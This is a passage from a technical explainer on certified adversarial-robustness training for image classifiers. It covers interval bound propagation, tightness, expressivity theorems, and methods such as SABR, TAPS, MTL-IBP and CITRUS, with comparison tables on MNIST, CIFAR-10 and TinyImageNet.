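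The smallest box is too hard to compute for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues take the limit of a very small input box, in which no ReLU switches on or off. They can then delete the inactive neurons and apply the earlier formulas for networks without ReLUs. On a small MNIST network, the resulting tightness estimate was within about 0.5% of the true value up to ε = 0.05 and within 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

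IBP training raises τ because the loss contains only the IBP radius, which shrinks if the network responds less to its input or if its paths stop cancelling one another. In the steering example, IBP gives x a weight of 3 because its two paths partly cancel. A single path with the true weight, 1, would leave the steering angle unchanged and make this part of the bound exact. Mao and colleagues prove that, in networks without ReLUs, a small step that lowers the part of the loss due to the perturbation doesn't lower τ. The theorem assumes that τ is the same for every pair of input and output, and that the IBP radius responds much more strongly to the weights than the true radius does.

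Rewriting a network this way usually limits the functions it can represent, because exact intervals fix most of the signs in the combined weight matrix, as the section on IBP explained. Results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 show the effect of this limitation. PGD (projected gradient descent) training uses attacks but no bounds. IBP-R adds a light interval penalty to attack-based training, and SABR, explained below, applies IBP to a small part of the box. The figures for COLT and IBP-R, except tightness, come from earlier publications.

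| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | τ | Certified | Accuracy, 8/255 | τ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Ordinary accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises, but the tightness that gives the best certified accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation. At ε = 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, because the verifier used after training relaxes several neurons jointly and splits into cases, so it works even when the intervals are loose. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. Tightness is therefore useful only as far as it helps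 certification, and for small perturbations plain IBP training gives up ordinary accuracy to reach far more tightness than the verifier needs.

A network's width and depth also affect how tight its certificates are. If the data vary in only k directions, a network can compress them into a layer of k neurons and reconstruct every point exactly. But when those directions are randomly oriented in a high-dimensional space, IBP widens a box by a factor of about 2k/π. For k = 100 that factor is 64, while the smallest box around the true outputs grows only eightfold. Wide layers avoid this bottleneck. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.8% to 63.3% at 2/255, whereas adding layers beyond seven made IBP-trained networks fit even their training images less well. Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy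 in every setting, but in their table it fell from 34.2% to 34.0% for IBP at 8/255.

### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

Two theorems seem to conflict on whether IBP training loses accuracy because no accurate network has tight intervals or because training can't find one.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that requiring tight intervals barely limits which continuous functions a network can approximate. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP intervals match the range of f on every box in that set to within δ at both ends. A box can be a single point, so the network also approximates f itself.

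Their proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps, clipped so that IBP's bounds always stay within the slice. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on a box can then add error. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, because the second network's outer ReLU clips negative values.

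The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It gives no training method and no useful limit on the network's size. The construction may need a bump for every box on a grid. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, even a grid with two steps per value has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ boxes.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then proved that IBP can fail on a dataset of just three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, so the network's output should be negative around −2 and 2 and positive around 0. Many networks classify correctly within any distance less than 1 of each point, but no ReLU network of any size has an IBP proof of this for every such distance.

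The output is continuous and changes sign at −1 and at 1, so it is 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network maps two different inputs to the same value, the IBP output for some box strictly between them includes that value. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose IBP output contains 0. The same is true of any symmetric interval that contains [a, b], so for some radius below 1, IBP fails to certify the middle point.

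The two results don't conflict, because the first allows a different network for each radius. Take f(x) = 1 − |x|, which has the right sign around all three points. Within a distance of 0.99 of each point, |f(x)| is at least 0.01, so every decision of a network with δ = 0.005 can be certified up to that distance. Another network can be certified up to 0.999, but no single network can be certified at every radius below 1.

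Mirman and colleagues say their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it applies only when the certified regions of different classes extend right up to each other. Training uses an ε fixed in advance, and at 2/255 the boxes around images of different classes should be well apart. Their second theorem drops this condition but covers only networks with one hidden layer. If the points 2, 4, 6, … alternate between the classes and the output must be exactly −1 or 1 at each, no such network can have IBP proofs of radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. Neither theorem rules out an accurate deep network that IBP can certify at a fixed ε, though such a network may be impractically large or hard to find.

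### Mixing attacks with intervals

The most successful methods since 2023 combine attacks, which find one bad input and so underestimate the worst-case loss, with IBP, which overestimates it. The resulting training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificate is still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

SABR first searches for an adversarial example with PGD, which repeatedly takes steps that raise the loss and moves back into the box if a step leaves it. It then applies IBP to a small box of radius λε around that example, inside the original box. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives training on adversarial examples alone.

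The two-pixel network from the earlier sections, with margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows the effect. For a radius of 0.3 around (0.5, 0.5), the true minimum margin is −0.1, and IBP gives a lower bound of −0.7. With λ = 0.1, SABR's attack may move the pixels to (0.77, 0.23), and the small box around that point has radius 0.03. On that box, the first difference lies in [0.48, 0.60] and the second is always negative, so IBP gives −0.1, which is the true minimum over the whole original box.

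TAPS divides the network instead of the input. It uses IBP for the first layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers within the resulting box of hidden values. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel. But if IBP has lost a dependence between hidden values, the attack can use combinations of them that no input produces. In the two-pixel network, the box before the ReLUs allows both differences to be 0.6 at once, so the attack again finds −0.7.

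MTL-IBP computes both losses on the whole box and averages them:

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (interval loss).

With α = 0.1, the two-pixel example gives 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.78, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.74.

All three methods enforce less tightness than full IBP training. When Mao and colleagues reduced λ in SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. They also found that tightness depends mainly on λε, the size of the box that passes through the network, and much less on ε itself.

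### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Published results for these methods came from different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the methods in one program, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised batches of images, and tuned every method systematically. The table shows accuracy without perturbation, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

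| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 / – | 99.5 / – | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
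| TAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

Training for certifiability barely reduces ordinary accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 even MTL-IBP loses 37 percentage points. Loose proofs account for little of this. The remaining problem is mostly that the networks make more mistakes, since the verifier can now certify nearly all the images that survive attack. For the IBP network at 2/255, 56.1% of images were still classified correctly under the strongest attack, and the verifier certified 56.0%. For MTL-IBP the figures were 67.7% and 64.4%.

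Tuning the methods equally also shrinks the differences between them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 10.4 points higher than IBP's in the original publications, but 8.4 points higher in CTBENCH. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are within 0.2 points of each other, although their ordinary accuracies differ by up to six points.

Reporting one pair of ordinary and certified accuracies per method can still mislead, because every method has settings that trade one for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts, the sets of configurations in which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. They tune all the settings together with an automatic search guided by a fast incomplete verifier. The search often found better configurations than the published ones, including those from CTBENCH. From this comparison,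 the most recent of its kind, they conclude that progress over the years has been smaller than claimed, especially for larger ε. No method is best in every case, but SABR tends to be better where high ordinary accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP gives stronger certified accuracy.

The same caution applies to the network of Melis and colleagues from the opening section, which reached 79.2% standard and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both figures are slightly higher than MTL-IBP's. Melis and colleagues built their method on CTBENCH's code but certified with α,β-CROWN, while CTBENCH used a different verifier, so the verifier may account for some of the 0.7-point gain in certified accuracy.

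### Training against one pattern for many images

All these methods train each image against its own worst perturbation. If the attacker has to add one pattern to every image, that is stricter than necessary. The usual robust training minimises

average over images of [ max over u of the loss at x + u ],

whereas a universal perturbation calls for minimising

max over u of [ average over images of the loss at x + u ],

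which is never larger. The second problem is harder to handle because the images no longer separate.

CITRUS, by Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, simplifies it by ignoring any pattern that fools only one image. If the worst pattern fools at least two, it is enough to train each image against patterns that also fool some other image. The method takes a small batch of images and finds an adversarial pattern vⱼ for each image xⱼ. The loss for image xᵢ is then

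the sum over all j ≠ i of the interval loss on a box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ.

(Here τ is a radius, not tightness.) The network thus trains on each image against the other images' patterns but not against that image's own. As in SABR, the small boxes stand in for the full set of harmful patterns, so the loss isn't a proven upper bound.

The images A and B from the section on universal perturbations have margins 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, for d between −1 and 1. The worst pattern for A is d = −1, where its margin is −0.5 and its loss is 0.97. CITRUS instead trains A against B's worst pattern, d = 1, where A's margin is 1.5 and its loss is only 0.20. If B also had the margin 0.5 + d, both images would share the same worst pattern and CITRUS would penalise both fully. CITRUS allows each pattern to fool one image. For example, if five images each fail under a different pattern, the worst-case accuracy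 on those five is 80%.

Xu and Singh evaluated the networks on groups of five test images, using a verifier for universal perturbations, and averaged the certified worst-case accuracies. Since the pattern can differ between groups, the average is also a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy when one pattern is applied to the whole test set. The table gives accuracy without perturbation, then this certified universal accuracy, in per cent.

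| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.7 / 94.8 | 66.8 / 59.4 | 48.9 / 39.1 | 25.9 / 18.5 |
| SABR | 98.8 / 95.4 | 79.2 / 65.4 | 52.4 / 41.6 | 28.9 / 21.5 |
| TAPS | 98.5 / 95.2 | 79.8 / 66.6 | 52.8 / 40.9 | 29.0 / 24.7 |
| CITRUS | 99.0 / 95.6 | 83.5 / 67.0 | 63.1 / 39.9 | 35.6 / 26.3 |

IBP training uses the full enclosing box, in which every image gets its own pattern. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CITRUS gains 16.6 points of ordinary accuracy and 7.6 points of certified universal accuracy over IBP. Most of this comes from using smaller boxes, since SABR, which also uses them, gains 12.4 and 6.0 points. The shared pattern matters more at 8/255, where CITRUS has 10.7 points more ordinary accuracy than SABR but 1.7 points less certified universal accuracy.

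In the ablation that best isolates the effect, at 8/255, Xu and Singh also trained each image against its own pattern. Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified universal accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%. Training against individual patterns therefore greatly reduces ordinary accuracy for almost no benefit if the attacker can't use them. However, the method takes more computation because a batch of n images produces n(n − 1) boxes.

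The comparison leaves out MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, CTBENCH's version has an ordinary accuracy of 36.0% and a certified accuracy of 27.7% when each image can have a different pattern. This certified accuracy is also a lower bound for a shared pattern, so MTL-IBP matches or beats CITRUS on both measures without being trained for a shared pattern. CITRUS may still have a higher true universal accuracy, because its verifier is incomplete. But the result suggests that better tuning of ordinary certified training can help as much as using the fact that the pattern is shared.

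### Training on a range of transformations

For transformations of a single image, the enclosing box can make training impossible. Suppose the image (0.5, 0.4) belongs to class A and (0.4, 0.5) to class B, and the brightness may change by up to 0.1. The first image's box is [0.4, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.5] and the second's is [0.3, 0.5] × [0.4, 0.6]. Both contain (0.45, 0.45), which no network can assign to both classes. The worst-case loss, averaged over the two boxes, is therefore at least ln 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss from giving each class probability 1/2. The images that can occur are easy to separate, since x₁ − x₂ is always 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. Because the boxes themselves overlap, replacing IBP with an exact verifier during training would not remove the problem.

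Treating the brightness shift as the input removes the obstacle and also changes what the network learns. Training over the box can narrow a first-layer neuron's interval only by shrinking its weights. If the shift is the input and the first two affine layers are merged, training can instead balance positive and negative weights, as in the edge detector from the section on IBP, so the neuron stays sensitive to contrast.

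For rotations, one can divide the range of angles into pieces and train on a small box for each. For a pixel 5.1 pixels from the centre of the image, a rotation by up to 30° in either direction moves the source point across several original pixels, so near the edge of an object the pixel's interval may run from black to white. A piece of 0.4° moves the source point by only 0.036 pixels. With bilinear interpolation, this changes the pixel's value by at most about 0.05, which corresponds to a box with ε of about 6/255. Pixels further out move more and need wider intervals or smaller pieces. Training on one randomly chosen piece per image keeps each step short, but a certificate for the full range must still cover every piece.

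Training a network for tight certificates against rotation requires computing interval bounds on the rotated pixels repeatedly, so the computation has to be fast. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduces Certified Geometric Training, which builds a verifier based on these bounds into training. Its algorithm for computing the bounds is orders of magnitude faster than the one in Semantify-NN, an earlier program by Mohapatra and colleagues. The method splits the range of rotation angles into pieces, and the chosen size of the pieces affects both ordinary and certified accuracy. In tests on several data sets, the trained networks achieved the best deterministic certificates for geometric transformations at the time, as well as high ordinary accuracy.

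Smaller pieces reduce the number of impossible images that the network must classify correctly, but each piece is still a box and allows some independent variation between pixels. Training on the whole enclosing box would give a stronger guarantee if it succeeded, because the certificate would also cover independent noise of the same size in every pixel. A network trained only on rotations may have no protection against such noise. Xu and Singh similarly warn that CITRUS can give a false sense of security when an attacker can tailor the pattern to each image.
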